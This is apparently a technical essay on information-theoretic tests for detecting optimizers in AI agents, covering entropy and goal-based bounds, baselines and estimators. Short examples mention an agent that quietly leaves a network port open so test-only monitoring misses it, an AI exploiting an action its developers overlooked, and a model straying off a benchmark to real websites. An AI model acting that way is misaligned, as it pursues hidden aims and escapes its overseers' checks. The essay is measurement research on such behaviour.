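This suggests testing a suspected optimizer by switching it off and measuring how fast entropy starts to grow. The theorem assumes that the uncontrolled system's next change depends only on its present state, and that the control adds to this change. It also gives no useful bound when the controller keeps the system more spread out than it would be without control. The passive entropy rate can then be negative, and Leighton and colleagues give a case where the best control uses no information.

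### Steering towards a goal

Entropy doesn't depend on which outcome becomes predictable, so the test can be useless for ordinary agents. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and an agent's task is to go out with an umbrella if it rains and without one if it doesn't. It can also stay at home, which always counts as failure. Let T be success or failure. Staying at home makes T fully predictable, so B is 1 bit. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time in either weather removes only 0.92 bits. This is less than B, so the test proves nothing about the agent, even though no blind agent could succeed on more than half of all days.

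A generalisation of the theorem from August 2026 replaces entropy with the KL divergence from a goal. The analyst specifies a distribution g(t|s), which gives the outcomes that the agent should bring about from each state. A policy's loss is its average divergence from this goal:

L = Σ p(s) D(g(·|s) ‖ p(·|s)),

where p(·|s) is the distribution of outcomes that the policy produces from s. Let L₀ be the smallest loss that any blind policy can achieve on the actual initial distribution. If the agent meets the goal exactly, then

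I(S;D) ≥ L₀.

The proof compares the agent with a blind copy that takes each action as often as the agent does overall but ignores the state. The average KL divergence of the agent's choice of action from the copy's is exactly I(S;D). Passing both sets of actions through the same dynamics cannot increase this divergence, so the agent's outcomes diverge from the copy's by at most I(S;D) on average. Because the agent's outcomes match the goal, this divergence is the copy's loss, which is at least L₀.

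An agent that falls slightly short of the goal needs a correction. In nats,

I(S;D) ≥ L₀ − L − c√L,

where c depends on the initial distribution. One value that works is

c = 1.05 + √(½ Σ p(s) ln² p(s)).

Because of the square root, even small failures lower the result substantially. In the umbrella example, the best blind policy tosses a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, so L₀ is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The agent's loss is only 0.01, but c is 1.54, so the last term is 0.15. The result is 0.53 nats, or 0.76 bits, whereas the older test certified nothing in this example.

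The new baseline is also easy to calculate because it doesn't require a search over initial distributions. The analyst starts with a blind policy that gives every action equal probability. In each round, for each action, the analyst divides the probability of each of the goal's outcomes under that action by its probability under the current policy, averages this ratio over the states and the goal's outcomes, and multiplies the action's probability by the average. With m possible actions, the loss after n rounds is within (ln m)/n nats of the minimum.

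The new bound can be much stronger than the older one even for an agent that never fails. Suppose a service breaks down in six equally likely ways, and an engineer has five possible repairs. One repair fixes either of two faults, and the other four each fix one of the remaining faults. An agent that always picks the right repair removes all the uncertainty about the fault, which is log₂ 6 or 2.58 bits. A repair that fixes only one fault leaves the service down for the other five, merging them into one outcome, so B is log₂ 5 or 2.32 bits. The older test therefore certifies only the difference, 0.26 bits. The best blind policy for the new baseline uses the two-fault repair a third of the time and each of the others a sixth of the time, which gives L₀ = 2.25 bits. This equals the mutual information between the fault and the agent's repair.

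If the test uses expected utility instead and the baseline still covers every initial distribution, no policy can beat the baseline. Any policy's average gain is an average over combinations of state and action, so it can't exceed the gain from the best combination. A blind policy gets exactly that gain if it starts in that combination's state and always takes its action.

Keeping the actual initial distribution avoids this. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (Bania, 2019) analyses how information limits the amount by which feedback can reduce cost relative to the best plan fixed in advance. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle* (Pacelli and Theodorou, 2026) derives a lower bound on the expected cost of any controller with noisy sensors. When the sensors provide no information, the bound equals the cost of the best fixed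 plan, and it falls as the information increases. An expected cost below that of the best fixed plan therefore proves that the controller received information.

For a single choice that succeeds or fails, the same idea gives a short formula. If the agent succeeds with probability p, and the best blind policy facing the same distribution succeeds with a lower probability q, then

I(S;D) ≥ p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

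Mutual information is the divergence between the distribution of real state-action pairs and the distribution of pairs matched at random. Randomly matched actions are blind to the state, so they succeed with probability at most q. Recording only success or failure cannot increase the divergence.

In the original guessing game, a blind player guesses the string with probability 1/32. The formula now certifies a positive amount for every player who sees at least one bit: 0.02 bits for a player who sees one, 0.12 for two, 0.47 for three, 1.52 for four and 5 for all five. It certifies 0.92 bits for the umbrella carrier, which is the true amount if all its failures come from going out with the wrong equipment, and 50 bits for an agent that always opens the 50-bit lock. It does worse on the six faults, certifying 1.58 bits rather than 2.25, because it uses only the overall success rate and ignores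 how a blind policy would do on each fault.

These limits can be loose in more realistic systems. Pacelli and Theodorou simulated a car following a figure of eight with a sensor that measured its position but not its heading. At the lowest sensor noise they report, their lower limit on the cost was only about a tenth of a standard controller's cost. The optimal cost for this problem is unknown, so some of that gap may be due to a suboptimal controller. Even so, an analyst inferring information from the controller's cost would have certified much less than the sensor supplied.

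Unlike the entropy test, all the goal-based tests need a list of goals. But the analyst can try many goals, because each inequality holds whatever goal, if any, the agent has.

### What the certificate is worth

Even a perfectly measured certificate establishes only state dependence, which any useful classifier has. A network that correctly labels pictures of ten equally common objects has 3.3 bits of mutual information between picture and label, but this doesn't show that it pursues a goal. Nor is a larger certificate better evidence of internal search, since the player with the highest score in the guessing game just copies its input.

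The dependence may not even involve observation. A streetlamp on a timer has no light sensor, but its switching shares information with the level of daylight because the timer and the daylight both follow the time of day.

Some researchers hope to use results like this one to show that successful agents must model their world. Success in a changing world may well require mutual information with the state, but that is a weak requirement. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, measure something closer to knowledge of how the world works. They consider an environment with n states and m actions in which all possible dynamics are equally likely beforehand. Observing a deterministic policy that is optimal for some non-constant reward then conveys exactly n log₂ m bits about the dynamics. With ten states and four actions,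 that is 20 bits.

This quantity differs from I(S;D). If the same action is optimal in every state, the optimal policy never varies, so it has no mutual information with the state. Learning that the policy is optimal still conveys 20 bits about the dynamics. The 20-bit figure also doesn't imply that the agent represents those dynamics internally, since a lookup table with the same policy would convey just as much.

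The Touchette-Lloyd bound adds little for most trained networks, because there are easier ways to establish state dependence. An analyst who can run the network can give it two different states and compare its action probabilities. If the probabilities differ, the actions depend on the state. This test requires no entropies, dynamics or blind baseline. With enough states, the analyst can also estimate the mutual information directly.

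A large entropy reduction is more useful as evidence when only the outcomes are visible. We might have snapshots of a database before and after an unknown program ran, but no log of what it did. If the contents became more orderly than any fixed sequence of commands could have made them, the program's actions must have depended on what the database contained.

That conclusion requires the analyst to know every command available to the program and what each one does. Suppose a player in the guessing game has a hidden key that resets any string to 00000. Pressing it every time removes all 5 bits of entropy without using any information. An analyst who didn't know about the key would still set B at 1 bit and wrongly certify 4 bits of mutual information. Hidden actions are the main reason to use the bound, but they also make B hard to establish. A capable AI system that found an action its developers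 had overlooked could cause the same error.

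## Choosing the variables and the baseline

In the guessing game, an analyst who left out one of the player's actions was misled by the hidden key. Other choices made before collecting data can change the result just as much. The analyst must decide what counts as the state, the action and the outcome, how finely to divide each, how far ahead to look, and what to compare the agent with.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that every measurement of agency depends on such choices. An observer has to pick a boundary between the agent and its surroundings, a set of causal variables, a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful and a rule for which changes in behaviour count as adapting. When a neural network controls an agent, for example, the boundary could enclose the whole network and the random number generator, or only the network's last few layers.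 Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong when an analyst has a definite question. Someone who wants to know whether an agent steers a company's test results has a good reason to measure test results. But the answer holds only for the variables chosen, and other variables can give the opposite answer about the same agent.

### A repairer and a bungler

Consider a language model agent that repairs software. When the model's text contains a command (a tool call), a program runs the command and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. The software has one of four equally likely bugs, each in a different file. The agent can apply any one of four patches, each of which fixes a different bug. A wrong patch leaves the bug in place and damages another file.

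Consider two versions of this agent, neither of which behaves randomly. The repairer reads the error message and applies the right patch. The bungler reads the same message but applies the patch for the next file, so the tests always fail. The mutual information I(S;D) between the bug S and the patch D is 2 bits for both agents. Their other scores depend on the choice of outcome variable T. Here, MEG is the highest score over all utility functions of T, and all figures are in bits.

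| Outcome variable T | Entropy reduction, repairer | Entropy reduction, bungler | MEG, repairer | MEG, bungler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript (all tokens read and written) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Tool call alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contents of the files afterwards | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Test result | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.42 |

An analyst who recorded only the tool calls would conclude that neither agent pursues anything, because each uses all four patches equally often and no fixed preference among patches predicts which one comes next. Entropy reduction distinguishes the agents when it is measured on the file contents, because the repairer always leaves the same working program and the bungler leaves four different broken ones. MEG distinguishes them when it is measured on the test result, because the goal of avoiding a pass predicts that the bungler never uses the right patch, but not which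 of the three wrong ones it picks.

### Text as the state

Researchers who train language model agents define states and actions in several ways. *SeeUPO* (2026) defines them at two levels. At the token level, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word) and the state is the text so far. At the sequence level, the action is a complete response and the state is that of the environment. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) instead takes the agent's whole interaction history as the state, because the agent may see only part of the environment. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) also uses histories as states, but counts only operations that reach the environment as actions and treats the model's written reasoning separately.

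These definitions suit training, but some of them make measurements useless. *Turn-PPO* (2025) points out that within a response, the next state is the current text with one token added. The outcome therefore reveals the action, as it did for the mouse, and effective empowerment over one step is just the randomness of the model's sampling. Raising the sampling temperature could increase it even if the text never affected anything outside the conversation.

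Using histories as states also makes the entropy test useless. A later history contains all of the earlier one, so its entropy can't be lower, however thoroughly the agent has organized the files. The Touchette-Lloyd bound then never gives a positive lower bound on information.

The choice of action variable matters too. An agent might summarise everything it has read and then always run the same command. The mutual information between its history and its response is high, but between its history and the command it is zero. The command is the better action variable for a question about effects on the world.

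### How finely to divide, and how far ahead to look

Merging a variable's values can lower mutual information but never raise it. If an analyst records only whether the repairer applied a patch, the mutual information falls from 2 bits to 0, because the repairer always applies one. A measurement of zero with coarse variables is therefore poor evidence that actions and states are independent.

Dividing too finely causes a different problem. Song and colleagues give the example of "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2", which describe the same state but would be counted as two by a method that counts distinct strings. Their own method maps each text to a list of numbers, in the hope that texts with the same meaning get similar lists.

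The choice of variables can raise or lower the measured entropy reduction. Suppose the repaired files also record the second, from 0 to 59, at which the agent finished. If every value is equally likely, this adds 5.9 bits to the final entropy, and the agent's entropy reduction falls from 2 bits to −3.9. The agent repairs software as well as before, but the analyst has included a variable that nobody was controlling.

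The outcome variable may also cover places where the agent isn't supposed to go. On a benchmark that imitates Reddit, Song and colleagues found that one model left for external websites, including the real Reddit, in 40% of its runs. These visits raised its effective empowerment even though it failed the tasks. They are noise in an estimate of task skill, but a safety analyst might want the outcome variable to include them.

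For the time span, they look k steps ahead with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ, where γ is between 0 and 1. The average distance is γ/(1 − γ), which is 1 step for γ = 0.5 and 9 steps for γ = 0.9. Neither value is likely to show the effect of a script that the agent schedules to run next week.

### Goals that fit anything and goals nobody measured

The transcript row of the table shows one of two extremes that MacDermott and colleagues describe, in which every deterministic policy can get the maximum score for goals about its own actions. The analyst just assigns a utility of 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token then adds 16.6 bits, so 500 tokens of deterministic nonsense score about 8,300 bits. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving actions out of the outcome variables, and mention penalizing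 complicated utility functions as an alternative.

At the other extreme, the analyst may never measure the variable that the goal concerns. Suppose each bug has four patches that all pass the tests, and the agent always chooses the one that leaves a network port open. Its MEG is 0 for the test result and 2 bits for the state of the port, so an analyst who recorded only test results would see no sign of the goal.

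That zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because no agent could have scored higher when every patch passes. Rajcic and Søgaard make the same point about a mouse in a cage with no cheese, where every behaviour scores zero. So it is worth calculating the highest attainable score before treating a low one as evidence that there is no optimizer.

An agent that follows instructions can look as aimless as the moody mouse, because its goal changes with each request. MacDermott and colleagues recommend including the instruction in T, so that the utility function can reward doing what the user asked.

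### Letting nearer variables stand in for distant ones

An unknown goal might concern events long after the measurement ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem on what they call pseudo-terminal goals that helps with this. Let T be a distant outcome and N a set of nearer variables. If T is independent of the decisions D once N is known, then

MEG toward T ≤ MEG toward N.

The proof converts any utility function over the distant outcome into one over the nearer variables:

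U′(n) = Σ p(t|n) U(t).

U′ is the average value of U to expect later, given the nearer variables N. The decisions affect T only through N, so p(t|n) is the same for every policy, and each policy has the same expected utility under U′ as under U. The two functions therefore produce the same family of imaginary agents. The maximum over all utility functions of N includes this family, so it can't be lower than the result for U.

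Suppose an agent wants customers to renew their subscriptions next month, and can influence renewals only through the files it leaves behind today. Its MEG toward the files is then at least as high as its MEG toward renewals. A low enough score for the files therefore rules out strong goal-directedness toward renewals, or toward anything else the agent could affect only through those files. The analyst can establish this today, even without having thought of renewals.

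The condition requires N to account for every connection between the decision and the distant outcome, including common causes. In the repair example, the tool call alone does not, because the bug influences both the choice of patch and the test result. This is why the repairer can score 0 bits toward the tool call and 2 bits toward the test result. The file contents satisfy the condition because they determine the test result.

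A high score for N doesn't show that the agent has the distant goal, because it might care about the files for their own sake. High scores are also easier to get for variables nearer the action. The bungler scores 0.42 bits for the test result but 2 bits for the file contents, and every deterministic agent gets the maximum score for the transcript. A good variable is near enough to the action to measure, but far enough away that some deterministic policies would score badly.

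### Altair's paradox

A similar problem affects measures that rank outcomes. In *Draft: Detecting optimization* (2023), Alex Altair asks whether any trajectory could count as strongly optimizing for the state it ends in. An analyst can always rank that state first. If someone tosses a fair coin 20 times and the analyst ranks the resulting sequence first, the result scores 20 bits. In a continuous system, a single state typically has probability zero, so the score would be infinite.

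Altair answers with Bayes' theorem. If the coin is fair, a run of 20 heads has a probability of about one in a million, the same as any other sequence of 20 flips. But a coin that always lands heads would produce the run with probability 1. Even if only one coin in 10,000 always lands heads, the odds after 20 heads are about 105 to 1 that this coin is one of them.

An analyst can also imagine a coin rigged to produce any given jumbled sequence. There are about a million such coins, one for each sequence, so the prior probability of a rigged coin must be divided among them. If that prior is one in 10,000, each coin gets about one in ten billion. A coin rigged for the observed sequence makes that sequence about a million times more likely than a fair coin does. This only offsets dividing the prior by a million, so the odds remain about 10,000 to 1 in favour of a fair coin.

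To extend this beyond coins, Altair uses description length. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a state x is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it. Each hypothesis gets a prior probability that halves with every extra bit of program. For a sequence x of n heads and tails, the evidence that something other than fair tossing produced it is then roughly n − K(x) bits. This is nearly a million bits for a million heads, which a very short program can print, but almost zero for a typical jumbled sequence, which needs a program about as long as itself.

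The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. No procedure can compute K for every string, partly because no general method can tell which candidate programs will eventually stop. An ordinary file compressor gives only an upper bound on K. For example, it would fail to shorten the binary digits of π, although a short program can print them.

An upper limit is still enough for a one-sided test. If an analyst fixes a uniquely decodable compression method before seeing the data, the chance that it shortens a random sequence by c bits or more is at most 2⁻ᶜ. Saving 20 bits is therefore strong evidence against chance, but saving none is only weak evidence for it, because another method might find a pattern.

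Non-randomness is much broader than optimization. An agent that deletes every file leaves an extremely compressible disk, while one that repairs a single bug barely changes the compressed size. In a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair mentions that an ice cube has lower complexity than the same amount of water, so a cold night would also produce a signal. The reply explains why "it was aiming for wherever it ended up" is usually a bad hypothesis, but doesn't give a general way to detect agents.

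The measure also needs a prior. Abel and colleagues list simplicity as one of the principles an observer has to choose. Changing the programming language changes the Kolmogorov complexity K by at most a constant that depends on the two languages. This constant hardly matters for a large dataset but can decide the result for a small one. In practice, the analyst can often do without a universal prior. As Altair observes, people worry about systems that pursue particular kinds of goals, not arbitrary rankings of states, so writing down a short list of targets in advance avoids most of the paradox.

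### What would have happened otherwise

Even with a fixed goal, the score depends on how likely each outcome would have been without the optimizer. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one participant imagined a robot that tidies a room. If the room would otherwise be tidy with probability 1/2,048, the robot scores 11 bits, but if that probability were 1/2, it would score only 1 bit. Another participant objected that finding this default distribution is the entire problem, and that it seems to depend on the observer's beliefs. The suggested remedy was to set up the same messy room with and without the robot, as a controlled experiment.

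That remedy works well for software, because an analyst can restore the same files many times. Control runs may show that a failing test passes half the time without any repair, so a pass counts for only 1 bit. *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, also by Altair, uses the term "counterfactual optimization" when discussing systems that move up or down the ranking by default. But if nothing ever happens without an agent, the baseline chance of success is zero and the score is infinite, so the analyst needs something else to act in the agent's place.

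For the repair agent, the choice might look like this. The pretrained model's success rate is made up. The untrained network gives all 100,000 tokens equal probability, and the repair requires ten particular tokens.

| Baseline | Chance of a correct repair | Bits for one success |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform choice among 4 patches | 1/4 | 2 |
| Uniform choice among 1,000 commands | 1/1,000 | 10 |
| Best blind policy | 1/4 | 2 |
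| Untrained network | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 166 |
| Pretrained model | 4/5 | 0.3 |

A uniform baseline is easy to compute, but listing 996 useless commands adds 8 bits to the measured optimization even though the agent hasn't changed. It also gives a command with two spellings twice the weight of a command with one.

The best blind policy is a better baseline than the uniform one for showing that an agent responds to its surroundings. If one bug caused 70% of the failures, always applying its patch would succeed 70% of the time, so a success would score only 0.5 bits, compared with 2 bits under the uniform baseline. The disadvantage is that the analyst has to know what each action does, as in the hidden key example.

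Comparing a trained network with an untrained one of the same architecture helps to show what training contributed. The untrained network's behaviour is very easy to outperform, as the 166 bits suggest, but the network is a demanding baseline for measurements of internal activity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a test on BERT, an early language model, in which simple classifiers used each layer's activity on 1,000 sentences from film reviews to predict whether a review was positive. They did better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

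A random network can preserve a great deal of information about its input, so information about the state inside a trained network may have nothing to do with training, let alone with an optimizer. The same test for parts of speech did find a significant difference in the middle layers. Beating an untrained network shows that training made a difference, but training also makes a difference in an ordinary image classifier.

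### The pretrained model and best-of-n sampling

A pretrained model is the natural baseline for judging what later training or selection changed. The usual measure is the KL divergence of the new distribution of answers from the model's original one. In the simplest case, best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers independently and the system returns the one that a reward function scores highest.

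Suppose no two answers tie, and describe each by its rank u, the fraction of the model's answers that score below it. For a single answer, u is evenly spread between 0 and 1. The best of n has density n uⁿ⁻¹, so its divergence from the original distribution is

∫ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16 this gives 2.77 − 0.94 ≈ 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits. Restricting the model to its top sixteenth of answers would give exactly 4 bits. Best-of-16 sampling is less selective, because all 16 draws fall outside the top sixteenth 36% of the time.

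Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. Their example is a model that answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, with a reward for answering 1. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, but the divergence can't exceed 1 bit. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. For n = 16, this guarantees an error below 0.01 nats when no answer has a probability above about 1 in 48,000. Long essays may easily meet this condition, but short tool calls often won't.

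An agent can also apply best-of-N sampling at every turn, as *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* describes. The divergences add up over turns, so ten turns of best-of-16 sampling could total as much as 26.5 bits.

These bits measure how strongly something outside the network selected among its answers, not an optimizer inside the model. The network's weights are the same for n = 1, where the divergence is 0, as for n = 16. The formula also doesn't depend on what the reward function prefers, so ranking all possible answers in a random order beforehand and returning the highest-ranked of 16 would also give 2.65 bits.

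Whether a system runs a search can depend on where the analyst draws its boundary. The model, the sampler and the reward function together run a search, because they generate options, compare them and select one. An analyst investigating a product should include all three, but one investigating the network alone should switch the selection off.

Selection pressure during fine-tuning changes the weights, but the fine-tuned model's divergence from the pretrained model doesn't reveal the mechanism behind its new behavior. A model trained to answer in French could diverge enormously from its English-speaking predecessor without pursuing any new goal. This baseline also can't be used to detect an optimizer in the pretrained model, because that model's divergence from itself is zero even if pretraining produced an internal search.

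### Trying many variable sets

Nobody knows in advance which variables an unplanned optimizer would steer, so it makes sense to try several. Three definitions of the state, three of the action, four outcomes and three time spans give 108 combinations. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, an agent that contains no optimizer will produce 5.4 false alarms on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 99.6%. Overlapping variables make the tests dependent, which usually lowers that chance but leaves the average at 5.4.

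The dead salmon result was a false alarm of this kind, because the analysis tested many brain locations without correcting for their number. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Here it would require a p-value below about 0.0005 for each combination.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends calculating p-values by running the full analysis on R null models, such as networks with random weights. If k of them score at least as high as the real network, then

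p = (1 + k)/(R + 1).

With 20 null models, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, which is enough for one test at the 5% level. With a Bonferroni correction for 108 combinations, the analyst would need 2,159 null models. The analyst can instead run all 108 analyses on each null model, put the scores on a common scale and keep only each model's highest score. Comparing the real network's highest score with these maxima accounts for the search across combinations, so 20 null models are again enough.

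Another safeguard is to explore freely on half of the tasks, write down one combination and a threshold, and then test them on the other half. The analyst should also report how many combinations were tried before the successful one. Taking the highest MEG over many utility functions is also a search, in this case over goals, so the null models need to go through an equally wide one.

These corrections don't fix a badly chosen baseline. The classifiers on BERT beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, so dividing the error rate by the number of layers would not have removed the result. The result disappeared only when the baseline was random networks.

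## Estimating the quantities from data

Every figure so far was calculated from exactly known probabilities. For a real agent, an analyst has only a sample, such as a list of states and actions or the outputs of a network's layers. An estimator is a rule for calculating an estimate of the quantity from that sample. It can have bias, which is error that does not average out over repeated measurements, and variance, which is the scatter between them. Bias is especially dangerous in a detector because it can produce consistently positive estimates for unrelated variables.

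### Counting

The simplest estimator counts how often each pair of state and action occurs, divides by the number of samples, and puts the resulting frequencies into the formula for mutual information. Suppose the state and the action each have 100 equally likely values and are independent, so the true mutual information is 0. There are 10,000 possible pairs. In a sample of 10,000, each pair occurs once on average, but by chance about 37% of them never occur and others occur several times. The formula treats this unevenness as dependence. The usual first-order approximation to the resulting bias, for variables with a and b values and N samples, is

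(a − 1)(b − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits.

This gives 0.71 bits for the example. The approximation is poor when most pairs are this rare, and the exact average reading is 0.81 bits.

The bias is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so 100,000 samples would reduce it to 0.07 bits. It also falls quickly when the variables have fewer values. If an agent chose among four patches without checking which of four bugs was present, 100 samples would give a false reading of only 0.06 bits.

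The errors in the frequencies average out to zero, but the errors in the mutual information do not, because it is a nonlinear function of the probabilities, as Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) point out in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*. Subtracting the first-order bias helps when most pairs occur many times. Guaranteeing a given accuracy takes many more samples. A formula in *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives a sample size large enough to put the value computed from the counts within a chosen distance of the true value. For an error below half a bit with 95% confidence, it requires about 24,000 samples for the four bugs and four patches, and about 36 million for two variables with 100 values each. These are worst-case figures, so an analyst will often need fewer.

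An analyst who can run the network can often do better than counting actions, because many networks output a probability for every available action. The analyst can average these probabilities over the sampled states and then calculate how far each state's distribution diverges from the average. The mean divergence is the estimate. In the example with 100 independent actions, every state gives the same distribution, so the estimate is exactly 0. The method works for a chess move or a single token, but not for a long response, because there are too many possible responses to list.

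### A small difference between large entropies

Entropy reduction is harder to estimate because it requires two entropies. Estimating an entropy from counts tends to give too low a value, since a sample misses many of the rare values. The two errors would cancel in the subtraction if they were equal, but an agent that changes the distribution of states also changes the error.

Suppose the initial state has 1,000 equally likely values and the agent reduces these to 500. The true entropy reduction is 1 bit, but estimating it from counts of 1,000 samples of each state gives only 0.58 bits on average. Counting can also overestimate the reduction. If the initial state has 1,024 equally likely values, and the final state is one particular state half the time and otherwise equally likely to be any of 262,144 others, both entropies are exactly 10 bits. With 1,000 samples, counting gives about 9.2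 bits for the initial state and 5.5 for the final one, a spurious reduction of 3.7 bits. If B is 0, the Touchette-Lloyd test would then indicate 3.7 bits of mutual information, even for a blind agent.

When every sample is different, counting gives no information about the reduction in entropy. The entropy estimated by counting a thousand different snapshots of a database is always log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits. If a thousand snapshots taken before a program ran and a thousand taken after are all different, the measured reduction is 0 whatever the program did.

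A small reduction in entropy is hard to detect even with an unbiased estimator. If each entropy is about 40 bits and has an independent random error of 1%, the difference has an error of nearly 0.6 bits, which would hide a true reduction of 0.3 bits. An outcome with few possible values, such as a test result, is therefore better when the question allows it.

### Nearest neighbours

Continuous measurements almost never repeat, so counting them requires dividing their range into bins. The KSG estimator, which Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger introduced in 2004, uses distances instead. For each sample (x, y), it proceeds as follows:

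1. Find the sample's k-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two samples is the larger of their distance in x and their distance in y.
2. Count the samples that are closer than this in x, whatever their y. Call this number nₓ, and count n_y in the same way.
3. Average over all samples to obtain the estimate in nats, ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(nₓ + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)⟩.

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If y depends strongly on x, samples that are close in x are usually close in y too, so few are close in x alone. This makes nₓ small and the estimate high. If the variables are independent, many samples are close in x but far apart in y, so nₓ is large and the estimate falls towards 0.

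This method works well for a handful of variables. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues found in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) that nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate in low dimensions than neural methods that use a critic (described next), and needed less time and memory. However, the estimate can never exceed ln N nats, because the counts nₓ and n_y have a minimum. With 500 samples, for example, the limit is about 9 bits.

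The number of dimensions is a more serious problem for a network's activations. As a rough rule, Abdelaleem and colleagues say the number of samples must be much larger than *r*<sup>*K*</sup>, where *r* is the range of each variable divided by the size of the smallest feature that matters, and *K* is the total number of dimensions. With ten intervals per dimension and ten dimensions, the sample would have to be much larger than ten billion, and a hidden layer may have thousands of dimensions.

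### Training a critic

Neural estimators replace distances with a second network, called a critic, which the analyst trains to tell real pairs from shuffled ones. In MINE (Mutual Information Neural Estimation), the critic assigns a score f(x,y) to each pair. The method relies on the inequality

I(X;Y) ≥ E_real[f] − ln E_shuffled[exp(f)],

where the first average is over real pairs and the second is over pairs matched at random. If both averages were exact, any critic would give a valid lower bound, in nats. Training looks for the critic that gives the highest one.

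But the averages come from a finite sample, and the second can depend almost entirely on very rare pairs with high scores. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) note that an event with probability 1/N has at least a one in four chance of never occurring in N samples. If the sample misses these pairs, the second average is too low, which makes the MINE estimate too high. It can then exceed the true value even though the inequality behind it is correct. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the published proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples.

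The scatter of these estimates can be enormous. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, show that the variance of MINE and similar estimators can grow exponentially with the true mutual information. For NWJ, a close relative of MINE, *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) proves that even with the best possible critic the variance is at least

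(exp(I) − 1)/N,

where I is the mutual information in nats. If the true value is 10 bits and there are 1,000 samples, the standard deviation is at least 1.5 bits. If the true value is 20 bits, it is at least 47 bits, so a single reading would be worthless.

### InfoNCE and its ceiling

InfoNCE avoids most of this scatter by turning the problem into a multiple-choice test. The critic sees one x together with K candidates for y, of which one is the true partner and the others come from other pairs. It gives every candidate a positive score, and the estimate is

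E[log₂ (score of the true partner / average score of all K candidates)].

The average includes the true partner's score, so it is at least 1/K of that score. The ratio therefore cannot exceed K, and the estimate cannot exceed log₂ K. With K = 1,024 candidates, the ceiling is 10 bits, so even a perfect critic would give the same estimate for two variables that share 50 bits as for two that share 5,000.

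The estimate also falls short below the ceiling. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, prove a tighter limit, which for a true mutual information of I bits implies

InfoNCE ≤ I − log₂[1 + (2ᴵ − 1)/K].

With 1,024 candidates, InfoNCE can report at most 4.96 bits when the true value is 5 bits, 7.68 when it is 8, 9.00 when it is 10 and 9.68 when it is 12. It therefore works well for showing that two variables share a few bits, but poorly for comparing two agents whose true values are near or above the 10-bit ceiling.

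Training longer does not raise the ceiling on InfoNCE's estimates, which is the logarithm of the batch size. When Abdelaleem and colleagues trained it on unlimited fresh data in batches of 128, its estimates levelled off near 7 bits (log₂ 128). Raising the ceiling by one bit requires doubling the batch size. The computation needed for the scores can also grow with the square of the batch size, which is why Foresti and colleagues could not finish their InfoNCE runs on raw images.

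### What a sample can certify

A cleverer estimator cannot avoid this kind of limit altogether. Suppose a procedure takes N samples and reports a lower bound on mutual information that is correct with 99% probability for every possible distribution. McAllester and Stratos prove that, for N of at least 50, its report is at most

2 ln N + 5 nats

with probability at least 96%, whatever the true value. This is 27 bits for 1,000 samples and 47 bits for a million. Certifying 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples.

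The proof uses the fact that mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so a lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on entropy. If 1,000 samples of a variable are all different, the variable might have an unlimited number of rare values or only a few hundred million, since repeats would be unlikely in either case. A procedure that is nearly always correct in both cases must therefore report a lower bound no higher than the entropy of the variable with fewer values.

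The theorem allows estimators that assume something about the distribution. For example, if the variables are jointly Gaussian, their correlations determine the mutual information. It also allows estimators that have no guarantee but happen to be accurate. An analyst can still show that mutual information is above zero, which is all that state dependence requires. The theorem is no obstacle for a choice among 30 chess moves, because the true value is below 5 bits. It matters most when both variables carry a lot of information, such as a hidden layer and a long text.

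### Subtracting one bound from another

Some quantities are differences between two mutual informations. Effective empowerment is one:

I(D;T|S) = I(S,D;T) − I(S;T).

A lower bound on effective empowerment requires a lower bound on the first term on the right and an upper bound on the second, and the neural estimators above supply no upper bounds. Subtracting one lower bound from another can give a value that is too high or too low. Suppose the terms are really 6 and 5.5 bits, so that effective empowerment is 0.5 bits. An estimator might give valid lower bounds of 5.8 and 4, whose difference is 1.8, or of 4 and 5.4, whose difference is −1.4. The estimator that Song and colleagues use for language model agents subtracts the scores of two critics trained with InfoNCE, and they acknowledge that some bias may remain.

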